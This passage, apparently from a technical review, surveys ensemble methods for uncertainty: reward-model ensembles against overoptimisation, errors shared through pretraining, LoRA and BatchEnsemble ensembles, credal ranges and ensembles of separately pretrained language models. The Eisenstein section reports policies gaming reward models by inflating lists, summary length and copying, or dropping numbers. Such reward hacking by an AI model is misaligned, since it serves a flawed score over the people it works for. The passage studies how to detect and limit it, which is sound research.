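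Pessimism alone did not stop overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, but it did when Coste and colleagues combined it with a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

This result looks much better than Gleave and Irving's, even though the members again shared a pretrained model. But spotting one member's extreme score is easier than ranking ordinary comparisons by how much a model could learn from them. The simulated noise was also random, whereas human raters may consistently prefer, for example, longer answers, and every member would learn that preference.

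### Members with different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the effect of the shared start. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights). Each model had its own seed, which determined its initial weights and which part of the same large text collection it saw. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times, with a different seed each time, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

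This let them build two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a fine-tuning ensemble, the members share a pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed. In a pretraining ensemble, each member comes from a different pretraining run.

The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without adding anything false. The first two used human preferences. The preference formula depends only on differences between scores, so a member could score every answer to a prompt 10 points lower without changing any prediction, and its score would then always be the worst case. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty that keeps the scores centred on zero.

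On ordinary held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more when choosing the best of 64 summaries. The table shows how much higher the chosen summary scored on average than a random one, both under the reward model that chose it and under others. The last two columns give the share of posts for which two reward models chose the same summary.

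| Weights | Rise, own score | Rise, same pretraining | Rise, different pretraining | Same choice, same pretraining (%) | Same choice, different pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 | 58.9 | 30.3 |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 | 43.3 | 26.2 |

At the largest size, the improvement from choosing outputs with one reward model was 89% as large when measured with other reward models that shared its pretraining, and 76% as large when measured with ones that didn't. Some of the overrating therefore came from the pretrained model, and an ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning can't detect that part. The fine-tuning seed had a larger effect in the biggest models, where two reward models with the same pretraining agreed on 43% of posts instead of 59%.

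To measure quality, Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned an even larger T5 model on the same preferences. The program used each ensemble's mean score to choose from 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers. The next table gives the percentage of prompts on which the larger T5 model scored the chosen answer higher than one from the original model.

| Task and weights | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
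|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The pretraining ensemble performed best in every row. Varying only the fine-tuning seed gave about 40% of the pretraining ensemble's improvement over a single model on Reddit summaries, and 50% to 70% on assistant answers. Averaging the members' rewards was usually the best way to combine them, or close to it, while taking the lowest did poorly overall. The case for pessimism was therefore weaker than in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

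The evaluator was trained on the same preferences as the ensemble members, so it might have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences, to compare answers from the largest models. On Reddit summaries, these comparisons confirmed the advantage of pretraining ensembles, but on assistant answers the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly. Single reward models were significantly worse on both tasks.

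Reinforcement learning was a much harder test for the small reward models. On Reddit summaries, reducing the drift penalty's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the T5 evaluator's score from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, from −0.39 to −1.31 with a fine-tuning ensemble, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with a pretraining ensemble. With the largest reward models and the weaker penalty, the two ensembles scored almost the same, 2.36 and 2.37, while the single model scored 1.73.

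These results partly support Gleave and Irving's explanation. A shared pretrained model makes the members more alike, and separate pretraining makes the ensemble more useful. But Eisenstein and colleagues did not repeat the active-learning test or measure the correlation between disagreement and error, so their results don't show whether separate pretraining would have improved either.

### Errors that every member shared

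Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that reinforcement learning had exaggerated even with pretraining ensembles:

- About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the figure was roughly 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, but nothing close to this.
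- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with fewer details has fewer that can be wrong.

These are real cases of answer C in the example. On the news task, where all the members rewarded short summaries, both kinds of ensemble brought only a small improvement, with little difference between them.

The members disagreed more as training went on, especially those from different pretraining runs, so their disagreement still gave some warning of the shift. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this warning is most reliable near the boundary between good and bad answers. Reinforcement learning can move the answers far beyond that boundary, where the members all extrapolate the same mistaken trend.

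Even the T5 models pretrained from different seeds were not fully independent, because they shared a design and a source of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with ones built on Google's Gemma. They used the reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. The pretrained models' token probabilities differed in the same way.

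The gap also appeared when Christian and colleagues fine-tuned both models with identical data and settings. It narrowed as they added data and was small after about 100,000 comparisons, but a gap remained between these two families and a third, Qwen. Christian and colleagues did not test ensembles, but the members of an ensemble fine-tuned from Llama alone would presumably share Llama's preferences, while in an ensemble that mixed families, those preferences could show up as disagreement between members.

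### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the members' scores can solve this problem without outside evidence or further assumptions. Write member $m$'s score for an answer as its true quality $q$ plus an error $e_m$. For any quantity $h$ that varies from answer to answer,

$$q + e_m = (q+h) + (e_m-h)$$

The scores are the same on both sides, so we cannot tell from them whether the quality is $q$ or $q+h$. In the example, answer C's scores of about 3 could belong to either an excellent answer scored correctly or a poor one that every member overrates by 2.5 points. Distinguishing the two requires something outside the ensemble, such as human judgment or a program that checks the answer.

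They also calculate how much shared error reduces the value of extra members. If the members' errors are equally large and have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $M$ members reduce the variance of the error as much as

$$\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In a test on real reward models, four were worth about 1.5. By this formula that corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, at which even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8. The figure of 1.5 may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes look exactly like an error that all the members share.

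In a separate test, five reward models chose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school arithmetic problems with known exact answers. The ensemble chose a correct attempt 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. None of the pessimistic or weighted rules clearly beat the plain mean. The small model that wrote the attempts got only 3% of them right, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.

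Two other papers also find that ensembles don't remove biases their members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble of reward models with a shared bias leads to the language model that is best by the biased average score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses ensembles of language models to grade answers against written criteria, and reports that this reduces the judges' individual biases but not their shared ones. Its method also discards the answers on which the judges disagree most, which could remove a case where one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the others miss.

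Another obstacle is the computation needed to run several large reward models during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls it prohibitive when scoring happens throughout reinforcement learning, and instead proposes a single reward model that outputs a calibrated range.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods that need less compute, all built on a single pretrained language model: several small networks on top of it, several adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian version of the last layer alone. No method was best in every case. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that left its weights fixed did much better when the model had already learned to score answers from 26 million comparisons. The study measured accuracy and calibration on a fixed test set, but did not test whether the uncertainty estimates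 prevent reward hacking when a second model is trained against the scores.

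## Ensembles of small adapters on a shared language model

Storing several fully fine-tuned copies of a large language model soon becomes impractical. One copy of LLaMA-13b, a model with 13 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, takes up 25 GB on disk and takes about six seconds to load onto a graphics processor. In *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) avoided storing full copies by training several adapters for one fixed model. An adapter is a small set of added weights. Each of theirs takes up 30 MB and loads in 0.1 seconds, so one model with five adapters needs 25.15 GB, compared with 125 GB for five full copies.

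### How an adapter changes the model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix $W$ of the original model fixed and adds a trainable correction:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ is 5,000 by 5,000, an adapter of rank 8 has 80,000 weights, compared with 25 million in $W$, but its correction can change the layer's output in at most eight independent directions.

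Training starts with $B$ at zero and random numbers in $A$. The product $BA$ is then zero, so fine-tuning begins from exactly the pretrained model. $A$ can't also start at zero, because nothing would ever change. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$, the gradients for the two small matrices are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial B} = \alpha\,G A^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A} = \alpha\,B^\top G$$

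Each matrix can change only if the other is not zero. $B$ starts at zero, so the first step changes only $B$. With plain gradient descent and a step size of $\eta$, the first correction to $W$ is $-\eta\alpha^2 G A^\top A$, which is the ordinary update restricted to the eight directions in the rows of $A$. Another member with a different random $A$ changes $W$ in eight other directions.

All members therefore make identical predictions before training, and differ afterward only because of the initial values of $A$ and the order of the training data. Wang and colleagues varied each of these while holding the other fixed. Varying either one made the ensemble better than a single adapter, but varying the data order helped more. Fort and colleagues had found that initialization contributed more in networks trained from scratch, where members start with entirely different weights, whereas members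 of an adapter ensemble share nearly all their weights.

### Six sets of multiple-choice questions

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained five adapters of rank 8 for 20 epochs on each of six sets of multiple-choice questions. Each adapter had 6 million trainable weights. Every answer was a single token, the letter of one option, so the pooled prediction was the average of the adapters' probabilities for each of the four or five options.

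On CommonsenseQA, the pretrained model with three solved examples in its prompt was well calibrated but often wrong. A single adapter was more accurate but overconfident. Across the six sets, averaging five adapters usually improved both accuracy and calibration over one adapter, while Monte Carlo dropout within one adapter helped only slightly. The table compares the five adapters with an ensemble made by retraining only the part of the last layer that scores the answer letters.

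| Questions | Training examples | Accuracy, adapters | Accuracy, last layer | Log loss, adapters | Log loss, last layer | Calibration error, adapters | Calibration error, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 1.27 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| ARC, easy | 2,249 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
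| ARC, challenge | 1,119 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.46 | 1.30 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 397 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 2.72 | 1.47 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 411 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 4.04 | 1.72 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The adapters were more accurate on every set, but their probabilities were poor where training data were scarce. Assigning a probability of 0.25 to each of four options gives a log loss of ln 4, or 1.39, and the adapter ensemble's loss was higher than that on the last three sets. On the science and engineering questions, its average confidence must have been about 80%, while its accuracy was 41%.

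*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (Balabanov and Linander, 2024) found the same limit with five adapters on another model, Mistral-7b. The ensemble overfitted much less than single adapters on CommonsenseQA, but made no significant difference on the two small MMLU sets. Disagreement between the adapters was also a poor guide to which questions were unfamiliar. Adapters fine-tuned on the science and engineering questions disagreed more on new questions of that kind than on social science or common-sense questions, probably because the science questions were harder.

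Both studies cover only single-token answers. Wang and colleagues note that the method also applies to free text, but they did not test it there. Free text has a huge number of possible sequences, a problem Malinin and Gales also had to deal with.

### Very strong weight decay

To reduce the overconfidence, Wang and colleagues applied weight decay to $B$, which shrinks its entries at every training step:

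$$B \leftarrow B - \gamma\,(g + \lambda B)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size, 0.00005, and $g$ is the gradient after the training algorithm has rescaled it to a size of roughly 1 or less. (The paper prints a minus sign before $\lambda B$, which would make the weights grow.) The usual strength, $\lambda = 0.01$, had almost no effect on overconfidence, so they tried values from 100 to 1,000. At 1,000, each step removes 5% of $B$. The two terms balance when $B = -g/\lambda$, so the entries of $B$ can't grow much beyond 0.001, and the model stays close to its pretrained state however long training lasts.

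Weight decay usually improved calibration but lowered accuracy somewhat. It also stopped the steep rise in log loss on the small datasets, which ensembling alone did not. Combining weight decay with ensembling consistently gave the lowest log loss. Decay on $A$ alone left the log loss high, and decay on both matrices lowered accuracy considerably.

Two other ways of limiting fine-tuning worked less well with ensembles. One penalises predictions that differ from the pretrained model's, and the other stops training after one to three epochs. At their strongest, both could remove the benefit of averaging because they kept the members too similar.

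### Members that multiply the shared weights

An earlier method also gives each member only a few weights of its own. In *BatchEnsemble* (2020), Wen, Tran and Ba multiply a shared matrix, entry by entry, by a small pattern for each member:

$$W_m = W \circ r_m s_m^\top$$

The method multiplies the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ by the $i$-th number in $r_m$ and the $j$-th number in $s_m$. A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns needs only 10,000 extra weights per member. Unlike LoRA, the method also trains the shared matrix.

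In a 32-layer image classifier, BatchEnsemble with four members used 10% more weights than a single network, while four separate networks use 300% more. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 78.3% for a single network, 80.3% for BatchEnsemble and 81.0% for separate networks, though BatchEnsemble was trained for 50% more steps than the single network. In English–German translation, BatchEnsemble reduced perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, from 4.30 to 4.26 but did not improve the BLEU score.

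In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) used BatchEnsemble while pretraining language models, whereas LoRA ensembles start from a finished model. Their language and image models, which had up to a billion weights, set new records on many of the 40 datasets tested. Plex combines large-scale pretraining with several other techniques, so these records do not show how much BatchEnsemble contributed.

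BatchEnsemble's multiplication restricts its members severely. If one member doubles the top-left weight of a two-by-two matrix and leaves the top-right and bottom-left weights alone, it has to halve the bottom-right one. Zamyatin and colleagues measured disagreement between members on CIFAR-10 by the Jensen–Shannon divergence and found 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for a deep ensemble. On the most strongly distorted images, disagreement was 0.008 for BatchEnsemble and 0.176 for the deep ensemble, and BatchEnsemble's calibration error was 0.308, close to a single network's 0.323. They suggest that BatchEnsemble's better results in 2020 came largely from wider networks and longer training.

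BatchEnsemble does better on tabular data and time series, where Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, found that it generally matched deep ensembles. On Californian house prices, both kinds of ensemble coped equally well with a shift in the inputs that made a single network's errors about five times as large. The variance between BatchEnsemble's members signalled the shift by rising from 0.001 to 0.073, but the deep ensemble's rose to 0.386.

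### One adapter against an ensemble of full networks

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning, mostly on image classifiers. Each member of the full ensembles trained all its weights but started from the same pretrained network. The ensembles had 16 members for the first two datasets in the table, four for iNaturalist and eight for the last two.

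| Dataset | Calibration error, full ensemble | Calibration error, one adapter | Calibration error, adapter ensemble | Log loss, one full network | Log loss, full ensemble | Log loss, one adapter | Log loss, adapter ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.100 | 0.014 | 0.035 | 1.181 | 0.745 | 0.671 | 0.587 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.037 | 1.138 | 0.536 | 0.569 | 0.342 |
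| iNaturalist (species) | 0.199 | 0.096 | 0.045 | 1.054 | 0.716 | 0.662 | 0.610 |
| ESC-50 (sounds) | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.410 | 0.322 | 0.461 | 0.328 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.038 | 0.345 | 0.234 | 0.292 | 0.208 |

On all three image datasets, a single network with one adapter was better calibrated than the whole ensemble of full networks. On CIFAR-100, switching from a full network to one adapter lowered log loss by 0.510, and averaging 16 adapters lowered it by only another 0.084. Much of the gain there came from training fewer weights, which left less room for overfitting. On the sound recordings, one adapter had a higher log loss than one full network, so the improvement came entirely from averaging. On the film reviews, the only language task, switching to an adapter lowered log loss by 0.053 and averaging lowered it by another 0.084.

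A control experiment supports the explanation for the image results. A single adapter of rank 128 has almost as many trainable weights as 16 adapters of rank 8. On CIFAR-100 it reached 77.0% accuracy and a log loss of 0.867, worse than a single rank-8 adapter (79.6% and 0.671). The ensemble reached 82.5% accuracy, so extra trainable weights helped only when they belonged to separate members.

The adapters also disagreed more than expected, choosing different labels for the skin lesions more often than the full networks, whose weights stayed close to the shared starting point. Mühlematter and colleagues attribute the ensemble's success to this variety and to the small number of trainable weights. How alike the members become depends on more than whether they share a pretrained model, although separately pretrained language models still differ more than adapters on one model.

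On CIFAR-100, pooling raised the adapters' calibration error from 0.014 to 0.035. Rahaman and Thiery had described this effect for members that are not overconfident. Temperature scaling the pooled predictions almost completely corrected the increase. It might also remove much of the full ensemble's calibration disadvantage, but not its lower accuracy of 79.8%.

Adapters save memory more than computation. Mühlematter and colleagues compared ensembles of 16 adapters and 16 full networks on an image classifier with 87 million weights. At prediction time, the adapters used 2.3 GB of memory and the full networks used 22 GB. A prediction took 15 milliseconds with the adapters instead of 83, because they ran together while the full networks ran one after another. One epoch of training took about 30 minutes for both ensembles. Each adapter still needs its own pass through the model, so five adapters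 on a language model need about five times the computation for every token.

### From disagreement to probability ranges

Pooling predictions can hide one adapter's strong preference for a different answer. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) describes a method that instead keeps the lowest and highest probability that any of five adapters gives to each answer. "Credal" refers to a set of probability distributions that are all considered plausible. The method returns a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers that this rule cannot exclude.

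| Question | Five adapters on answer A | Five adapters on answer B | Pooled probability of A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.70 | A |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.55 | 0.80 | A or B |

The pooled prediction assigns a higher probability to its top answer on the second question, but one adapter ranks B first, so the program returns both answers. It can return both even when all the adapters rank A first. For example, if one adapter gives A 0.45 and B 0.30 while another gives A 0.52 and B 0.48, A's range of 0.45 to 0.52 overlaps B's range of 0.30 to 0.48. Adding adapters can widen these ranges but never narrow them.

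For short written answers, the program computes the probability that each adapter gives to each complete answer. It groups two wordings together only if every adapter classifies them as having the same meaning. It also raises every upper limit by the probability of the answers it never wrote out, which makes the program more cautious.

Manchingal and colleagues varied the adapters' ranks, learning rates and training samples as well as their seeds. This partly addresses the objection in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) that disagreement due to random starts alone mainly reflects chance in training.

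The experiments tested the method on three language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, the method gave a single answer 73–91% of the time and was right in 89–98% of those cases. The observed accuracy fell within the predicted range in 24 of 30 confidence bins. Most of the misses were in the highest-confidence bins, where the adapters agreed too closely.

Another test replaced each question's passage with a different one. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the share of single answers fell from 31–48% to 4–8%. The next table compares the ranges with averages of the same five adapters on Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy is measured on the 80% of questions with the least uncertainty. Detection is the percent chance that an altered input gets a higher uncertainty score than an intact one. For the averaged adapters, the score is either entropy or disagreement, whichever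 did better.

| Questions | Accuracy (%), averaged | Accuracy (%), ranges | Detection, averaged | Detection, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 87.3 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 92.0 | 91.5 | 72.3 | 88.2 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 83.5 | 84.5 | 69.9 | 70.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 99.5 | 99.8 | 76.7 | 78.1 |
| ARC, challenge | 95.0 | 95.3 | 74.2 | 78.3 |

The ranges clearly improved detection on TriviaQA with a passage, but most of the other differences were small. On Qwen, one of the other two models, the averaged adapters' mutual information detected altered inputs better than the ranges did. The main benefit of the ranges is that they provide a rule for when to answer without requiring a tuned threshold.

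As Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge, the rule offers no protection against errors that all the adapters inherit from the pretrained model.

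## Separately pretrained language models when training text is scarce

Pretraining every member separately can remove some of the errors that adapters inherit from one shared model, but it repeats the most compute-intensive stage of training for each member. This may be worthwhile when compute is more plentiful than text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3%. If this continues, developers will have more compute than new text to use it on. Kim and colleagues therefore fixed the text at 200 million tokens, put no limit on compute, and looked for the training method with the lowest log loss on held-out text. All losses below are in nats per token.

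### Repeated passes and strong weight decay

When the training text is fixed, extra compute can go into more passes over it or a larger model. Both eventually cause overfitting, where the model fits its training text more closely but predicts new text less well. Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on 200 million tokens. A common rule for limited compute recommends about 20 tokens per weight, or 10 million weights for that much text, so their largest model was 140 times the recommended size. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the best models made four to eight passes over the text. The largest model did worse than one with 600 million weights, and the lowest loss was 3.75.

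To limit overfitting, Kim and colleagues tuned the weight decay separately for each model size, together with the number of passes and the learning rate. The best values were 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual strength. Larger models now always did better, and the losses closely followed the curve

$$\text{loss} = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

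where $N$ is the number of weights in billions. Doubling the size roughly halves the distance to 3.43, which is the limit for an infinitely large model. Kim and colleagues compare training methods by such limits because, with unlimited compute, the method with the lowest limit eventually wins.

For the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Kim and colleagues checked the curve by training models with 1.5 and 3.2 billion weights. Its predictions were off by only 0.005 and 0.008, which supports the limit for single models. The curve for ensembles with a growing number of members was also stable, since fitting it to at most four members gave almost the same result as fitting it to at most eight. Kim and colleagues did not test the limit for ensembles whose members also grow in size.

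### A lower limit with several models

The models in each ensemble were the same size and differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Kim and colleagues averaged the models' raw scores, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities. With models of 300 million weights, the distance to the limit shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of models.

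| Method | What grows without limit | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, tuned weight decay | Model size | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-weight models, same settings as the best single model | Members | 3.34 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-weight models, settings tuned for ensembles | Members | 3.27 |
| Ensemble of ever larger models | Members and their size | 3.17 |

Three members with 300 million weights each did better than the estimated limit for single models, a loss of 3.43. By the fitted rules, two such members have a loss of about 3.46, compared with about 3.51 for one model with 600 million weights. But the members need to be large enough, since even an unlimited number of models with 150 million weights would not reach 3.43.

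The best members for a large ensemble are not the best single models. They make twice as many passes with half the weight decay, so each overfits more:

| Settings chosen for | Loss of one model | Limit of the ensemble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best single model | 3.57 | 3.34 | 0.23 |
| The best large ensemble | 3.71 | 3.27 | 0.44 |

Each member of the second group is 0.14 worse, but averaging removes 0.21 more, so the ensemble improves by 0.07 in the limit. If the distance to the limit shrinks exactly in proportion to one over the number of members, the second group does better than the first when each has more than three members.

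Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, use random-feature models to explain why ensembles can benefit from longer training. Let $C_{\text{own}}$ be a member's average squared error and $C_{\text{shared}}$ the average product of two members' errors on the same input. An ensemble of $M$ members then has an average squared error of $C_{\text{shared}} + (C_{\text{own}} - C_{\text{shared}})/M$. In models with as many features as training examples and no noise in the labels, $C_{\text{own}}$ keeps growing as training continues, but $C_{\text{shared}}$ stays bounded. Averaging therefore reduces the part of the error that grows, so a larger ensemble can often benefit from training for longer.

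They also trained language models on 10 to 100 million tokens. Held-out loss was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes through the data and then rose. When several models were averaged, the loss reached its minimum later and rose less afterward. At equal training compute, four averaged models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model twice as wide.

### Why one larger model did not catch up

These results do not contradict the theorem by Ruben and colleagues that, with a tuned penalty on large weights, one random-feature model always beats an ensemble with the same total number of features. The hidden units of a random-feature model are not trained, so the theorem does not cover gains that come from networks learning different features. Kim and colleagues point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li about data in which any one of several features usually gives the right answer, but using all of them is better.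 A single network tends to learn only one of the features, while separately trained networks learn different ones, like the two cat detectors that had learned whiskers and ears.

Kim and colleagues did not check which features their models had learned, but two of their experiments fit the explanation. Training ten models jointly lowered the loss by only 0.02 compared with a single model, so the separate training runs matter. They also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which has eight alternative blocks of weights in each layer and uses two of them for each token. Its loss was 3.577, compared with 3.587 for an ordinary model that uses the same number of weights per token. Extra weights within one training run did not provide the same benefit as separate runs, although this was only a first test of one such model.

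Varying only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of the ensemble's benefit, and varying the data order helped slightly more. The ensemble's advantage over one larger model may depend on text being scarce, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find that ensembles become competitive only at larger scales when total size and data are held fixed.

### How much text an ensemble saves

Kim and colleagues trained ordinary single models on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to their best losses. They used the curve to estimate how much text this standard method would need to match the loss of each alternative. With 200 million tokens, the best single model with strong weight decay matched the standard method with 2.09 times as much text. For an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion weights each, the ratio was 3.75. The headline ratio of 5.17 is for the limiting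 loss of 3.17, with infinitely many infinitely large members. The standard method would need about 1.03 billion tokens to reach that loss.

The figure of 3.75 is the firmer of the two because it describes an ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained. The limit of 3.17 required fitting one set of curves as the number of members grew, then another curve through their limits as the members got larger. Small errors in this limit matter because loss falls slowly as data grow. If two methods have losses of the form $E + A/D^{\alpha}$ on $D$ tokens, with the same floor $E$ and exponent $\alpha$, the saving is

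$$\left(\frac{A_{\text{standard}}}{A_{\text{ensemble}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The fitted exponents range from 0.23 to 0.24 and the floors from 1.89 to 1.96. With an exponent of 0.235 and a floor of 1.9, the standard loss is 1.85 above the floor and the ensemble limit is 1.27 above it, which gives a saving by a factor of about 5.0. If the limit were 3.20 instead of 3.17, the factor would be 4.5. Kim and colleagues call the limits rough estimates.

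They expect the saving to persist with more text because, under the formula, it does not depend on $D$. But their largest dataset had only 1.6 billion tokens, so this is an extrapolation.

An ensemble can also achieve a low loss when many of its members come from the same training run. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens. Eight separate models, each trained for 32 passes over the text, had a loss of 3.048 when pooled. They then split the same total of 256 passes between two runs and saved a copy of the model every two passes. They raised and lowered the learning rate between copies to make the copies differ, and later copies also learned from the predictions of the one before. A weighted average of all 128 copies had a loss of 3.003.

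Mandal and colleagues estimate data savings of about 10 times for the separate models and 12 times for the copies, or 12.9 times with 960 passes. These figures are not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17 because they use a different baseline. Learning from earlier copies was also meant to improve each copy individually, so the lower loss does not show that the copies disagreed more than separate models.

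### Question answering and mathematics

Kim and colleagues chose their methods by loss alone, then tested the models trained on 200 million tokens on three sets of questions about science and everyday physics. The best single model with ordinary weight decay averaged 55.3%, the best with tuned weight decay 60.7%, and the ensemble of five large models 64.4%. The reported 9% gain is the difference in percentage points between the first and last of these scores. Stronger weight decay and larger models account for more than half of it. On a wider set of seven tests, the total gain was 6.9 points, of which ensembling contributed 2.4.

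For mathematics, they continued pretraining Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Further training | Tokens of mathematical text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.25 |
| One model, default settings | 4 billion | 30.59 |
| One model, smaller batches | 4 billion | 34.48 |
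| One model, smaller batches and four passes | 4 billion | 35.82 |
| Ensemble of two | 4 billion | 38.79 |
| Ensemble of four | 4 billion | 40.35 |
| Ensemble of eight | 4 billion | 40.58 |
| One model, default settings | 73 billion | 39.23 |

The ensemble of eight, trained on 4 billion tokens, beat the model trained on all 73 billion, which Kim and colleagues count as 17.5 times better data efficiency. Ensembling contributed about half of the ten-point gain over the default settings on 4 billion tokens, and smaller batches and repeated passes contributed the rest. The model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use smaller batches or repeated passes, so the 17.5 figure overstates how much data ensembling alone can save. The ensemble also took more training, since eight models making four passes process 128 billion tokens.

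These eight models all started from the same Llama weights, so they were not separately pretrained. Averaging their weights gave 41.34%, slightly better than averaging their predictions. Averaging the weights of two models pretrained from scratch reduced accuracy on the science and everyday physics questions to 35.4%, far below either kind of single model. Weight averaging usually works only when models lie in the same basin of the loss landscape, so these results suggest that the mathematics models stayed close together while the separately pretrained ones did not.

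### What a lower loss shows about uncertainty

The drop in loss from pooling equals the spread, so it also measures how much the members differ. A single member tuned for use in an ensemble had a loss of 3.71, and eight pooled together had a loss of 3.32, so the spread was about 0.39. This means the pool typically gives the correct next token about 1.5 times the probability that a single member does, because the members help correct each other's errors.

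A spread of 0.39 is an average over all the held-out text, and it could be the same whether the members disagree mostly where they are wrong or by similar amounts everywhere. Only the first pattern would help a user spot wrong answers. Kim and colleagues did not measure calibration or test whether disagreement was higher on questions the models got wrong.

The loss curves suggest that the members share most of their errors. If the lowest possible loss, with unlimited text, is about 1.9, one member is 1.81 above it. Differences between members account for 0.39 of that gap, about a fifth. Adding members beyond eight would lower the loss by only 0.05 more. All the members trained on the same 200 million tokens, so they lack the same facts. The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain, but the shared error would still be the larger part even if the true value were 2.5.

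Disagreement between the models also depends on the training settings. With the same text and model size, doubling the number of passes over the text and halving the weight decay nearly doubled the limiting spread, from 0.23 to 0.44. A threshold for flagging doubtful answers would therefore need to be reset when these settings change, as it does when network width changes.

### Distilling eight models into one

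To avoid running eight models for every token, Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight into one student with 300 million weights:

1. Generate text from the eight trained models, without any prompt.
2. Mix it with the original text, at nine parts generated to one part real.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the mixture.

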